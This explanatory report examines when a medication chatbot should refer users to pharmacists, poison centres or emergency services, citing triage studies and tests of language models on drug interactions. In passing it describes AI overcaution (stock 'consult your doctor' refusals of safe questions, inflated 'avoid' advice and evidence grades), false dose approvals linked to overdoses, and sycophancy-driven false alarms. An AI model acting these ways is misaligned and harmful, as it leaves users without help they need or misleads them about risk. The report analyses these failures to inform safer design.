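# When a language model answering medication questions should hand off to a pharmacist

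## Medication questions, and who can answer them

People who take medicines have questions between appointments. A parent gave a child ibuprofen at noon, the fever is back at four, and the parent wants to know whether it is too soon for another dose. Someone on a blood thinner has a headache and wonders which painkiller is safe to take with it. Others have forgotten a contraceptive pill, have had a cough since starting a blood pressure tablet, or feel well again and would like to stop an antidepressant. Most of these questions are covered by a general rule, usually in the leaflet inside the box. It is harder to tell whether the rule fits a particular person, who may be pregnant, have weak kidneys or take five other medicines.

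Pharmacists have long answered medication questions at the counter. Many people now type these questions into a chatbot, a program that uses a language model to write replies. The chatbot can answer, ask a follow-up question, or hand off. A hand-off means leaving the decision to a human, either by telling the user whom to ask or by connecting them directly.

### How many people ask a chatbot

The best recent figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in late June 2026, reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). It found that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. These included getting information about treatments (22% of adults) and getting help deciding whether to see a doctor (15%), which is in effect asking the chatbot whether they need a hand-off. The detailed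 results (Pew Research Center, 2026) show that 51% of adults use chatbots, and 44% of those users ask about treatments.

The 22% is a rough proxy because Pew did not ask specifically about medicines. "Treatments" includes surgery and physiotherapy as well as tablets, and someone with a quick dose question might have ticked only the box for getting health information quickly, which 28% ticked. The true share is probably below 34%, but it is hard to be more exact.

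Other polls give similar figures. A KFF poll from late February 2026, reported by PBS, found that about 3 in 10 adults had sought health information from AI in the past year, while about 8 in 10 had gone to a doctor or other professional. So most people have not replaced professionals with AI, but cost gives some a reason to. According to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 found that, among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not. "Ask your doctor" is not much use to people who cannot pay, but a pharmacist might be able to help them, since in many places pharmacists answer questions for free.

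### What a pharmacist has that a chat lacks

A community pharmacist, who works in a shop rather than a hospital, starts with the dispensing record, a list of what the pharmacy has supplied to the person and when. In some countries pharmacies share these records. The dates are useful because someone who collects a month's tablets every two weeks is taking too many or giving them away, and someone who has not collected any since spring has probably stopped taking them. The record omits herbal remedies and supermarket painkillers, and it doesn't show whether the person took what they collected.

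The pharmacist can fill some of those gaps by asking. A chatbot can ask too, and a user can type in their weight, kidney disease or other treatments, so Chauvin (2026), in *Automédication par l'intelligence artificielle*, goes too far in calling a machine incapable of taking these into account. But an ordinary chat contains only what the user types or photographs, and users often don't know which facts matter. Some would also rather not share them. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 26% of people who used chatbots for health were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot. The pharmacist also sees the person, and can notice slurred speech or how small a child is.

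A pharmacist can also act on a problem. If a prescription looks wrong, the pharmacist can phone the prescriber and get it changed, rather than advising the patient to raise it at the next visit. Pharmacists can also refuse a sale, and they are personally accountable for their advice and can lose their licence over it.

I would not want to lean too hard on the power to refuse, since it works only before the medicine leaves the shop.

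In *Vous demandez des conseils médicaux à ChatGPT ?*, Olcina (2026) pictures the typical chatbot user as already at home, ill, with the medicine box in hand.

### Pharmacist, prescriber, poison centre, ambulance

The level of care is where the person is sent and how fast: self-care, pharmacist, prescriber, poison centre or emergency service. Self-care means the person can manage alone, with the leaflet and perhaps an answer from the chatbot.

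A pharmacist can answer questions about the medicine itself, such as whether two products interact, what to do about a missed tablet, or whether a new symptom is a known side effect. The prescriber, usually a doctor, chose the treatment and knows what it is for. Questions about stopping an antidepressant should go to the prescriber, who can weigh the risk of the illness returning against the reasons for stopping, and then plan how to lower the dose.

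Poison centres handle cases in which someone has taken a medicine they shouldn't have, or too much of one, such as a toddler who has chewed a grandparent's heart tablets. Toxicology specialists decide whether the person can stay at home based on the substance, the amount, the person's weight and the time elapsed. In France and the United States, anyone can call a poison centre. In the United Kingdom, the poisons service advises clinicians and the public calls NHS 111, so a chatbot that doesn't know the user's country can send them to the wrong number. Emergency services are for danger that is already visible, such as a person nobody can wake, or a swelling face and difficulty breathing after an antibiotic.

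The French medicines agency, ANSM, directs people with questions about their own medical situation to their doctor, pharmacist or care team, and tells them to call 15, the French ambulance number, in a medical emergency.

### A hand-off and a stock line

Chatbots have recommended professionals from early on. BIP Occitanie (2023), a bulletin from the drug safety centres of Toulouse and Montpellier, printed a reply about the misuse of medicines in which ChatGPT declined to give medical information and recommended "a qualified health professional". The editors invited readers to contact either centre, if only to check ChatGPT's answer. Their invitation was a better hand-off than ChatGPT's because it named specific centres.

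When a model adds "Consult your doctor or pharmacist" to the end of a full answer, it leaves the decision to no one, because the user will probably act on the answer. Giving that line in place of an answer does leave the decision to a human, but it doesn't tell the user whom to contact, how soon, or why. If someone on a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen, a useful hand-off would tell them to call the pharmacy before taking anything, to mention the blood thinner by name, and to hold off on the ibuprofen in the meantime. It would also include safety-net advice, which tells the user which specific signs or events should make them seek help, and from whom. Here, black stools or a blow to the head would be reasons to get urgent care.

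A chatbot can refer people too often or not often enough. Over-referral is handing off a question that the model could have answered safely, or sending the person to a more urgent service than they need. Suppose a healthy adult took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets six hours ago, has had no other medicine that day, and asks whether they can take two more. This is within the dose limits on the leaflet. A chatbot that replies "please speak to your doctor" leaves this person with an evening of pain or a consultation fee, and perhaps teaches them to ignore such advice next time.

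Under-referral means answering or reassuring a user who needs a human, or sending them to a service that is too slow. Suppose another adult asks the same question, but has had toothache for two days and has taken well over the daily limit of paracetamol by combining tablets with a cold remedy that also contains it. This person feels fine, but paracetamol can injure the liver for a day or more before someone feels ill. The antidote works best early, so this person needs a poison centre or a hospital immediately. A chatbot that replies "yes, two more" has also given a false approval, which means telling a user that a dose or combination is allowed when the rules prohibit it.

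The two people may well type the same words. The chatbot could tell them apart by asking, "What else have you taken since yesterday?" Until it has asked, neither answering nor handing off to a pharmacist is clearly right.

### The harms on record

ANSM issued a public warning, *Médicaments et traitements*, in late November 2026, based on eight reports in France between 2024 and 2026. What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026) notes that one of the eight involved a hospital stay. Two people took too much paracetamol. A pregnant woman took too much of a migraine medicine after following a chatbot's directions. In another case, according to Chauvin, a machine translation garbled a prescription and the patient received the wrong product.

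The press accounts don't quite agree. Olcina describes all eight cases as overdoses, but the translation error contradicts this. Claereboudt (2026) reports in *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses* that the agency attributed most of them to dosing errors, which seems the safer version. Chauvin's headline refers to serious poisonings, but only one of the eight people was hospitalized, which is weak support for the plural.

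The ages in Olcina are unusual. They range from 17 to 89, but half the people were 18 or under, so four of the eight must have been 17 or 18. Eight cases are too few to generalize from, but surveys of adults mostly miss this age group.

Neither Olcina nor Chauvin reports which chatbots these people used, what they typed or what the chatbots answered. A chatbot may have stated a wrong limit, stated a correct limit that did not apply to the user, or given a sound answer that the user misread. It may even have added the stock line. The missing details matter because each of these cases would need a different fix.

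ANSM also worries about people stopping a treatment they need, and expects cases of every kind to increase. Its deputy director, Alexandre de la Volpilière, told people to ask a professional rather than raise a dose on their own or on an AI's advice. The agency's practical advice is slightly less strict. *L'ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l'IA pour doser les médicaments* (Loupia, 2026) summarises it as checking every chatbot answer in the leaflet or with a health professional, which implies that the leaflet is enough for some questions.

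Barus, de Canecaude, Schiro and five colleagues (2026), from drug safety centres in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne, had published *When generative AI goes off the rails and leads to adverse drug reactions* in the journal *Therapies* three months earlier, on 28 August. Centres like theirs collect the reports on which ANSM relies, so adding the paper's cases to the agency's eight could count the same patient twice.

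### Why eight reports give no rate

Comparing eight cases with the 300 million people who, according to an OpenAI figure that Chauvin repeats, ask ChatGPT about health every week doesn't show that the danger is negligible, because neither number is the right one for calculating the risk.

The eight cases are spontaneous reports, meaning that somebody chose to send them in. For a case to be reported, a person has to come to harm, and somebody has to suspect the medicine, find out that a chatbot played a part, and write it down. Most harms presumably go unreported, and ANSM itself thinks eight is an undercount. The reporting system was also built for other purposes. ANSM's *Qu'est-ce qu'une erreur médicamenteuse ?* explains that the agency's collection of medication errors covers errors that stem from the product, such as a confusing label or name, but not errors in how people use it. *Atorvastatin-Associated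 Liver Injury*, a study of a cholesterol drug, describes how staff code each drug in the national database as suspect, concomitant or interacting. Those codes are for drugs, so a chatbot's part may be recorded only if the reporter thought to mention it.

Reports can mislead in the other direction too. French doctors should report as soon as they suspect a link, even an uncertain one, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Ce que disent l'ANSM et la loi aux médecins*. That rule is sensible because it helps catch dangers early, but it means a report doesn't prove the link. Some of the eight people might have taken the same dose without a chatbot.

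The denominator is even less reliable. The 300 million covers every kind of health question worldwide, and there is no public count of the medication questions people in France asked chatbots over those years. The eight reports are consistent with very different rates of harm, as two hypothetical cases show. If every harm led to a report and people asked 100 million questions, the rate would be 8 in 100 million. If one harm in a hundred led to a report and people asked a million questions, the rate would be 800 in a million, which is ten thousand times higher.

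The regional centres recorded 58,934 cases of adverse effects in 2025 alone, according to ANSM's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026). Dividing the eight chatbot reports by a total like that gives chatbots' share of the reports, not the risk to a person who asks one. Even a true rate would need a comparison, because people also misread leaflets, follow bad advice from relatives and guess. And nobody files a report when a chatbot prevents harm, for example when someone follows its advice not to take extra tablets.

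## How pharmacists, poison centres and nurse lines decide when to refer

Pharmacists, poison centres and nurse lines sorted medication questions long before chatbots existed, and they have documented much of how they do it. Researchers have also measured their error rates, which can't be calculated from the eight French reports because those lack denominators. These rates are a fairer standard for a chatbot than perfection, because the human services also miss a good deal.

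### Questions at the counter

Pharmacy students learn mnemonics for dealing with customers who want to treat themselves. The best known is WWHAM. *Assessing community pharmacists' responses to pregnancy-related nausea and vomiting* (2025), a study from Jordan, lists its five questions, which ask who the medicine is for, what is wrong, how long it has lasted, what action the person has tried so far, and what other medication they take.

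"Who" comes first because customers often buy for somebody else, and a dose that suits the buyer may be wrong for a four-year-old. For the adult with toothache who wants two more paracetamol tablets, the questions about action and medication matter most, because the answers should reveal the cold remedy.

WWHAM is a list of things to ask, with no step for deciding whether to refer. *An Exploratory Study of Over-the-Counter Medication Counseling Topics in Community Pharmacies* (2026) presents it alongside several alternatives, some of which include such a step. In QuEST, the pharmacist establishes that self-care is appropriate before suggesting any. ENCORE has a step called "refer", and SCHOLAR-MAC adds allergies and other conditions. Dutch pharmacy students learn a mnemonic similar to WWHAM, but according to *Design of a Pharmacy Curriculum on Patient Centered Communication Skills* they must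 also form a working diagnosis and decide whether self-treatment is an option. The mnemonic helps them gather the facts for that decision, but they need clinical knowledge to make it.

### When self-care ends

Some symptoms, such as blood in diarrhoea, mean that any customer should be referred. In *History taking and response to an adult diarrheal case*, a study of drug shops in Gondar, Ethiopia, the correct response was to supply rehydration salts and send the patient to a health facility immediately. Combining treatment advice with a referral is often the best response for a chatbot too.

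Other referrals depend on the medicines a customer already takes. ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure tablet, can cause a dry cough. A customer with that cough may ask for a syrup, but needs the prescriber to consider a different tablet. A pharmacist who doesn't ask about current medication will probably sell the syrup. *Information-gathering for self-medication via Eastern Indonesian community pharmacies* (2015) describes a study that sent people into pharmacies with this problem.

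The usual answer also doesn't apply to some customers because of their age, pregnancy, illness or other medicines. A baby under three months with a fever needs to see a doctor the same day, since fever may be the only sign of a serious infection. Ibuprofen taken in late pregnancy can harm the baby, and it can worsen kidney disease. People who take many medicines have more possible interactions, because five medicines make 10 pairs and ten make 45.

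Pharmacists refer these people to a doctor by default, but can answer the question themselves if they have a reason to. For example, a pregnant woman with a headache can usually take paracetamol, and the pharmacist can tell her so. For some products, the rules already specify whom to refer. British pharmacists can sell a fluconazole capsule for vaginal thrush to women aged 16 to 60, but refer pregnant women and anyone outside that age range.

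### A poison centre's arithmetic

Poison centres make their rules more explicit, at least for common drugs, but they did not always agree on them. Before 2006, the paracetamol dose at which American centres sent someone to hospital ranged from 120 to 201 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so whether a toddler was sent to hospital could depend on which centre took the call.

Dart, Erdman and colleagues (2006), in *Acetaminophen Poisoning*, which uses the American name for paracetamol, wrote a common procedure. For someone who has taken a single large dose, it runs roughly like this:

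1. Ask the person's age and whether they meant to do harm. Then ask which product they took, how much, over what period, and what else they took with it.
2. If anyone states or suspects self-harm, or that another person gave the drug maliciously, send the patient to an emergency department immediately, whatever the dose.
3. Do the same for signs of poisoning, such as repeated vomiting, tenderness under the right ribs or confusion.
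4. Otherwise, compare the dose with a threshold. If nobody knows the dose, refer.
5. Time the journey so that the hospital can take blood four hours after the dose, because the panel could not recommend an earlier test.

Someone who first calls more than 36 hours after an accidental single dose, and is well, needs no further checks for paracetamol poisoning.

The decision to refer depends first on intent and then on dose, because even a small dose taken in a suicide attempt means going to hospital. A chatbot that went straight to calculating the dose would get that case wrong.

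Fox, Dalton and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-hospital assessment and triage of paracetamol (acetaminophen) exposure*, updated the referral thresholds for the United States and Canada. Each threshold is the lower of a dose per kilogram of body weight and a fixed dose. Dividing the fixed dose by the per-kilogram dose gives the body weight below which the per-kilogram dose applies.

| Period over which the person took it | Refer to hospital at or above | Per-kilogram figure applies below |
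|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 200 mg/kg or 10 g | 50 kg |
| Within 48 hours | 150 mg/kg a day or 6 g a day | 40 kg |
| More than 48 hours | 100 mg/kg a day or 4 g a day | 40 kg |

For a 12 kg toddler who has just drunk from a bottle of children's paracetamol, the threshold is 12 kg × 200 mg/kg = 2,400 mg. The usual American liquid has 160 mg in 5 ml, so the child would reach the threshold at 75 ml. If the parent is sure that only 30 ml is missing, the child took at most 960 mg, or 80 mg/kg, and can stay at home.

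A 70 kg adult who has been taking 5 g a day for toothache is over the daily limit on the packet, so a chatbot that allowed another dose would be giving a false approval. On the second day, this adult is still below the 6 g threshold for hospital referral. After 48 hours the threshold drops to 4 g, and the same daily dose is above it. The level of care therefore depends on how long the person has been taking the drug.

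Under the 2006 guideline, that adult would have stayed at home on day three. The guideline applied the 4 g threshold only to people thought to be more vulnerable, such as those with alcoholism, those who had fasted for a long time, and those taking the tuberculosis drug isoniazid. Read literally, the new table also covers someone who has taken exactly 4 g a day, the maximum daily dose on a British packet, for three days. Dart and colleagues had warned against using their guideline in other countries without checking that local conditions match. A chatbot with users in many countries would have to determine which country's table to apply.

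The thresholds look more precise than the evidence behind them justifies. The 2006 panel graded its 200 mg/kg threshold for children under six a B, but its thresholds for older patients a D, the weakest grade. The evidence that delaying treatment is harmful is stronger. In one large group of overdose patients that Dart and colleagues cite, 0.4% died when doctors gave the antidote within 12 hours, compared with 19% when they gave it after 48 hours. Some of the patients treated late were presumably sicker already, but the difference is very large.

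### How many callers stay at home

In 2024, American poison centres handled nearly 2.1 million cases of exposure to possible poisons, including medicines and household products. *National poison center statistics, 2024* reports that 66.6% of these people stayed where they were, without medical treatment. This figure understates how often callers are told to stay at home, because 24% of cases came from healthcare facilities, where the patient was often already in hospital (America's Poison Centers, 2026). Excluding those cases would raise the share to about 88%, if none of them were counted as managed on site.

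Local figures fit that estimate. Minnesota Regional Poison Center's *Annual Reports* show that 93% of residential cases were managed at home in 2025. Its *2024 Annual Report* shows that even among cases passed on by nurse lines, 88% stayed at home.

These percentages count decisions, and a decision to keep someone at home can be wrong. The national outcomes are reassuring, since 83% of exposures had at most a minor effect. Outcomes also differed by intent, which is why the specialist asks about it so early: 7.6% of intentional exposures ended in major effects or death, compared with 0.3% of unintentional ones.

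In *A Survey of Primary Care Offices*, Austin, Brooks and colleagues (2012) asked 100 American doctors' offices how they would handle three common poisoning scenarios if there were no poison centre. The offices would have sent 82.5% of the calls to 911 or an emergency department, whereas Minnesota's poison centre kept about nine in ten callers at home. The survey answers were hypothetical and the scenarios won't match Minnesota's calls exactly, but the gap is large. Staff who lack a threshold for referral send most callers to emergency care, and their caution is reasonable given what they know.

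*Tele-triaging* (2025), an interview study of pharmacists on the New South Wales poisons line, describes them as relying on clinical judgement that changes with experience, rather than following an algorithm as some services do.

### How nurse lines lean towards caution

Nurse lines handle a much wider range of complaints, with less time for each. Many American lines use protocols from Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, a company founded on the work of two doctors, Schmitt for children and Thompson for adults. Its *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2026) reports 265 protocols for children and 268 for adults, mostly one per symptom.

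The nurse finds the caller's most serious symptom, opens the matching protocol and asks its questions in order of urgency, from symptoms that need an ambulance to problems the caller can manage at home. The first "yes" determines the level of care, and the nurse can stop there. Newborns and pregnant women have their own protocols, which the nurse tries before the general ones.

Nearly every rule for unclear cases favours the more urgent option. If two protocols give different answers, the caller gets the more urgent one. A nurse may raise the urgency for someone with a complicated history or a long way to travel, but the guide discourages lowering it and mentions legal consequences. An adult or child who sounds very sick or weak should come in even if the answer to every question was "no".

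The guide's rule for callers who want a quick piece of information without triage is "When in doubt, triage", which fits medication questions especially well. Someone who asks a chatbot about the maximum dose of ibuprofen may want only that information, but may also have been vomiting since morning.

Callers who stay at home get safety-net advice. For example, the parent of a child with a sore throat should call back if the sore throat is the main symptom and lasts more than 48 hours, if a fever lasts more than three days, or if the child gets worse. The guide keeps such lists short because trying to cover every worst case would frighten people and still leave something out.

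### How often telephone triage is wrong

England's NHS 111 phone line uses cautious triage on a large scale. Callers first speak to a handler without medical training, who follows a computer program. The handler passes about half of them to a clinician, usually a nurse, who calls back and triages them again. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, followed 98,946 calls from 2019 and 2020 that went through both steps, and checked which callers went to an emergency department or were admitted to hospital within 24 hours.

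The call handlers identified more of the people who later went to an emergency department, rating 93.5% of them as needing care within six hours, compared with 80.4% for the clinicians. But the call handlers also raised more false alarms. Only about 21% of the people they rated as needing care within two hours went to an emergency department, compared with 46% for the clinicians.

The clinicians' miss rate depends on which callers are counted. Sexton and colleagues found possible under-triage, which here amounts to under-referral, in 1.7% of all calls. But of the callers who entered hospital within a day, 18.6% had received a rating less urgent than six hours. Most callers don't need urgent care, so a service can miss nearly a fifth of those who do and still have a low miss rate overall. Neither figure is exact, since some people got worse after the call or entered hospital for a planned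 procedure.

Which clinician answered the phone mattered more than almost any characteristic of the patient, even though all the clinicians used the same software. After adjusting for symptoms, age and other factors, the odds of missing a patient who was then admitted to hospital were about 16 times higher for clinicians at the top of the usual range than for those at the bottom.

These calls do not include people whom NHS 111 sent straight to an ambulance or told to look after themselves. Earlier research that Sexton and colleagues cite found that 11% of callers told to look after themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and most of them had urgent needs by then. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, 1,200 of 40,261 adults who contacted NHS 111 later died or needed organ support. The service had advised 310 of the 1,200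 to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment.

Clinicians with more training do not always under-triage less often. Graversen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, had assessors rate recorded out-of-hours calls. Clinically relevant under-triage occurred in 3.7% of nurses' calls and 7.3% of general practitioners' calls, but nurses over-triaged about twice as often. The two groups seem to have settled on different trade-offs between these errors, rather than one being plainly better at triage.

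Comparing undertriage rates between services is risky. *Factors associated with undertriage* (2021) mentions figures from 0.04% in Copenhagen to 10% in a systematic review, and attributes much of the spread to differing definitions and protocols. Safety also varies with the type of patient. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a review in which telephone triage was safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of those with urgent problems and 46% of those in high-risk groups. A chatbot company's report of "97% safe" on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence of safety for the people most likely to come to harm.

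### Actors on the phone and at the counter

Routine records show who went to hospital, but seldom what the nurse or pharmacist forgot to ask. To find out, researchers use simulated patients, who are actors following a script and volunteering only part of the information in it. The staff don't know which caller is the actor, and the researchers decide the right answer beforehand. Kunow and Langer (2025), in *Simulated patient methodology for the investigation of community pharmacy practice*, count pharmacy studies of this kind in at least 52 countries and call the method the gold standard.

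Telephone triage doesn't always err on the side of caution, at least when the caller doesn't sound ill. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (2008), actors phoned 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres with problems of low or moderate urgency. Staff asked on average 21% of the questions that the researchers considered obligatory. They chose the right level of care in 58% of calls, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%.

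The Dutch team also wrote sets of matching cases that differed in one decisive answer. A nurse who never asks for that answer can still get one of the cases right by luck, so scoring only the outcome makes the service look better than it is. The two paracetamol users who type identical words to a chatbot are the same kind of pair.

Horvat, Koder and Kos (2012), in *Using the Simulated Patient Methodology to Assess Paracetamol-Related Counselling for Headache*, sent actors with three scripts to 17 Slovenian pharmacies. In one script, the actor asked for something for a headache. In the other two, the actor asked directly for a product. The patient in one of these had a simple, short headache, while the patient in the other had a severe, long-lasting headache, had taken paracetamol for too long and was drinking alcohol.

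The pharmacies did significantly better when the actor described a symptom than when the actor asked for a product by name, but even then their mean score was 2.17 out of 4. Staff seem to treat a request for a named product as a sale rather than a consultation. That is awkward for chatbots, because "can I take two more paracetamol?" is a product request. However, the study was small, and its score covers the content and manner of the advice, so it can't be converted into a rate of missed referrals.

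Pharmacists may also fail to apply what they know. In *The Knowledge–Practice Gap in Pharmacists' Management of Suspected Meningococcal Disease* (2026), researchers surveyed pharmacists and had ten actors make 305 pharmacy visits in four Saudi cities, reporting symptoms that suggested meningitis or blood poisoning. As the title indicates, the pharmacists' practice fell short of their knowledge. Exam questions would have missed this gap, and they may well miss the same gap in a language model that can list the warning signs when asked.

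A Dutch programme, which pharmacies pay to join, sends an actor to each pharmacy four times a year and scores it on its use of the WWHAM questions, among other things. In *Using simulated patient methodology to assess sick day guidance in community pharmacy*, the actor asked about diarrhoea in an elderly relative with diabetes. Diarrhoea is common, but dehydration can make some diabetes and blood pressure tablets dangerous, so the pharmacist has to find out who the patient is before recommending anything. Pharmacies that pay for these visits are probably keener than most, so their scores would overstate how well pharmacies in general perform.

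*An Exploratory Study* found that relatively few people consulted the pharmacist about over-the-counter medicines, and that the conversations that did happen only partly matched the frameworks. For people who don't consult a pharmacist, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is the information printed on the packet.

### What a chatbot can borrow

Asking first should be easier for a chatbot than for a nurse, because a chatbot has no other callers waiting. In the English data, calls of under five minutes had 66% higher odds of missing someone who then entered hospital than calls of 10 to 15 minutes. A chatbot's user may still lose patience, so it helps to follow the nurses' order. They start with the question most likely to reveal danger and stop as soon as an answer settles where the person should go.

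Explicit thresholds suit software well, provided that someone keeps them current and matched to the user's country. They depend on an accurate history, as Fox and colleagues stress. A user may guess at the number of tablets, and one who intends self-harm may hide it. Software that uses the poison centres' thresholds should also adopt their rule of sending anyone who has taken an unknown dose to hospital.

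Default groups are useful for a language model too, but it should ask about them sparingly. It makes sense to ask about pregnancy and kidney disease before answering a question about ibuprofen. If the model asked the same questions of everyone who wanted to know whether to take a tablet with food, people would soon start clicking past them.

A pharmacist can see the customer and the dispensing record, but a language model in an ordinary chat can see neither. Nurses on phone lines also work without seeing the patient, and Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, point out that the lack of visual cues raises the risk of under-triage. But a nurse can still ask a parent to hold the child near the phone and listen for wheezing. A model in a typed chat can't hear the patient, so it can hardly apply the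 rule about callers who sound very sick.

NHS 111 call handlers can err on the side of caution because a clinician rings many of the callers back. In an earlier study by the same group, those clinicians lowered the urgency in 74% of cases. A typical chatbot has no clinician checking its referrals, so when it refers too readily, the first person who can correct it is the pharmacist or emergency nurse the user has already gone to see.

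## Drug interactions: what models catch, miss and invent

Two medicines interact when one changes the effect of the other, or when their effects add up. Herbs, foods and alcohol can interact with medicines too. A pharmacist checks for interactions by first identifying everything a patient takes, down to the ingredients of each product. The pharmacist then looks for pairs that interact, grades how serious each interaction is, and decides what that patient should do about it.

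Most tests of language models skip the first step, because the researchers give the model a complete drug list, and many stop before the last step. Researchers usually compare the model's answers with a commercial database such as Lexicomp, also sold as UpToDate Lexidrug, which grades each pair of drugs with a letter. A means no known interaction, B means no action needed, C means monitor the patient, D means consider changing the treatment, and X means avoid the combination.

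### The list a user types

Patients often don't mention the herbal medicines they take. In *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, Phan, Vo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 658 outpatients with long-term illnesses at two Vietnamese hospitals. Almost half used herbal medicines, and 96% of those users had not told their healthcare providers. About half of them thought herbs were safe because they were natural, and someone who believes that is unlikely to mention them to a chatbot either. But 35.5% said nobody had asked, and a chatbot can easily ask about herbs, teas and supplements before it checks for interactions.

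Asking doesn't always solve the problem, because several local plants were missing from all four databases the team searched. For those plants, "no interaction found" means only that nobody has entered one. Pharmacists also have limited information here. Narumoto, Maruo and colleagues (2026), who tested nine models on which medicines to stop before surgery, note that there is little standard guidance on supplements and over-the-counter products.

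A model can also miss an interacting ingredient in a product the user names. *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an eight-year-old boy who flushed after an infusion of the antibiotic ceftriaxone. He had earlier taken a steroid syrup containing 5% alcohol, and the alcohol had reacted with the antibiotic. ChatGPT-3.5, a very old model, attributed the flushing to a spreading infection and gave an allergy as a second possibility. The boy's first doctors had diagnosed an allergy.

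### Misses and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of real interactions that a model flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. If a chatbot hands off whatever it flags, low sensitivity leads to under-referral and low specificity to over-referral. Both figures are needed to judge a model, since one that warned about every drug pair would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

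*ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* (Lee, Simon and colleagues, 2026) tested the free version of GPT-5 on 40 invented cases of patients about to have an anaesthetic, running each case twice on 5 October 2025. Judged against Lexicomp, 76 of the 80 answers were complete, a sensitivity of 95%. The other four answers each identified at least one major interaction. They came from four different cases, and GPT-5 answered each of those cases completely on its other run. Every case contained an interaction, so the test can't show how often GPT-5 raises false alarms.

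A dental study supplies the missing half. *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (2025) put 500 simulated wisdom-tooth patients to five models between July and October 2025. Each model saw the full medication list and had to reply with a single letter grade. Three surgeons agreed on the right grade for each case, consulting databases when they needed to. The published rates imply that 50 cases called for action (D or X) and 450 did not, which gives these counts:

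| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 50 | False alarms, of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 42% | 0 | 261 |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 56.7% | 1 | 195 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | about 56% | 3 | about 200 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88% | 55% | 6 | about 200 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 18% | 100% | 41 | 0 |

If GPT-5 had sent everyone it flagged to a pharmacist, about four in five of those trips would have been unnecessary. DeepSeek-Chat would have sent nobody unnecessarily, but it would have reassured 41 people who needed a change of treatment. It still had the highest overall accuracy, 91.8%, because 90% of the cases needed no action. A program that always answered "no action" would have scored 90%, so overall accuracy is close to useless for judging hand-offs when most cases are harmless.

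Real patients' lists produced even more false alarms. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Türkiye in September 2025 and asked only for interactions graded D or X. GPT-5 raised 726 alerts. UpToDate's checker graded 80 of them D or X and listed no interaction for 349. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate graded D.

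The paper's headline sensitivity of 69.8% and specificity of 52.4% measure how well GPT-5 told D from X among patients who had a serious interaction, not how well it told an interaction from none. The count of 349 probably overstates how much GPT-5 invented, because the team did not count deliberate combinations, such as two blood pressure drugs, as interactions. Intensive-care patients also receive drugs that few people take at home. Even with these limits, GPT-5 called far too many drug combinations serious.

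### What web search changed

Letting a model look things up should help with both kinds of error. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested this in summer 2025 with GPT-4o, an older model. They used 83 lists of three to six medicines, each containing one interaction or none, according to Lexicomp. The model had to name the interacting pair or reply "No interaction". It tried each list five times from memory and five times with a single web search.

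Search raised the average share of correct answers from 54.7% to 69.2%. The gain came entirely from the lists with an interaction. GPT-4o got 18 of these 59 lists right on all five tries from memory and 43 with search. Of the 24 lists without an interaction, it got 15 right on all five tries from memory and only 2 with search.

Search reduced missed interactions but produced many more false alarms. Henry and colleagues suggest the false alarms come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. Another plausible cause is that web pages rarely cover drug pairs that don't interact, so a search for two drug names mostly finds warnings. Some of the difference may also come from the search version of GPT-4o being a separate model.

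The quality of a model's sources may matter more than their breadth. *DART* (2025) gave a small open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, summaries of official Italian drug documents, and its sensitivity to interactions rose from 22.9% to 84.3% without a loss of precision (the share of its warnings that were right). *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model* found that a system tied to an expert-written database gave more correct but slightly less complete answers than nine general models to questions about herbs and supplements in cancer care.

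### When "be careful" becomes "avoid"

A model that draws on a curated source may still grade drug interactions poorly. ClinicalKey AI is a tool for clinicians that writes its answers from the publisher Elsevier's medical library. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared it with Lexidrug on 280 pairs of drugs known to interact. The two agreed on the type of mechanism in over 99% of cases but differed in what they advised. ClinicalKey AI advised avoiding 174 of the combinations and modifying treatment for 32, while Lexidrug advised avoiding 110 and modifying treatment for 108.

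Together, the two kinds of advice covered 206 pairs in ClinicalKey AI and 218 in Lexidrug. The AI tool was therefore giving stronger advice, without finding more pairs that needed action. It also rated the evidence "high" for 85% of the pairs, compared with 23.5% in Lexidrug. As in the anaesthetic study, every pair was a known interaction, so specificity remains unknown.

Some of the disagreement involved cancer tablets such as erlotinib taken with acid reducers such as omeprazole, which can cut absorption of the cancer drug by roughly half. ClinicalKey AI tended to advise against the combination, but a cancer specialist might find a way to manage it, because stopping the acid reducer can leave a patient in discomfort and switching cancer drugs may mean using a less effective one. A patient who reads "avoid" in a chat might simply stop taking one of the two.

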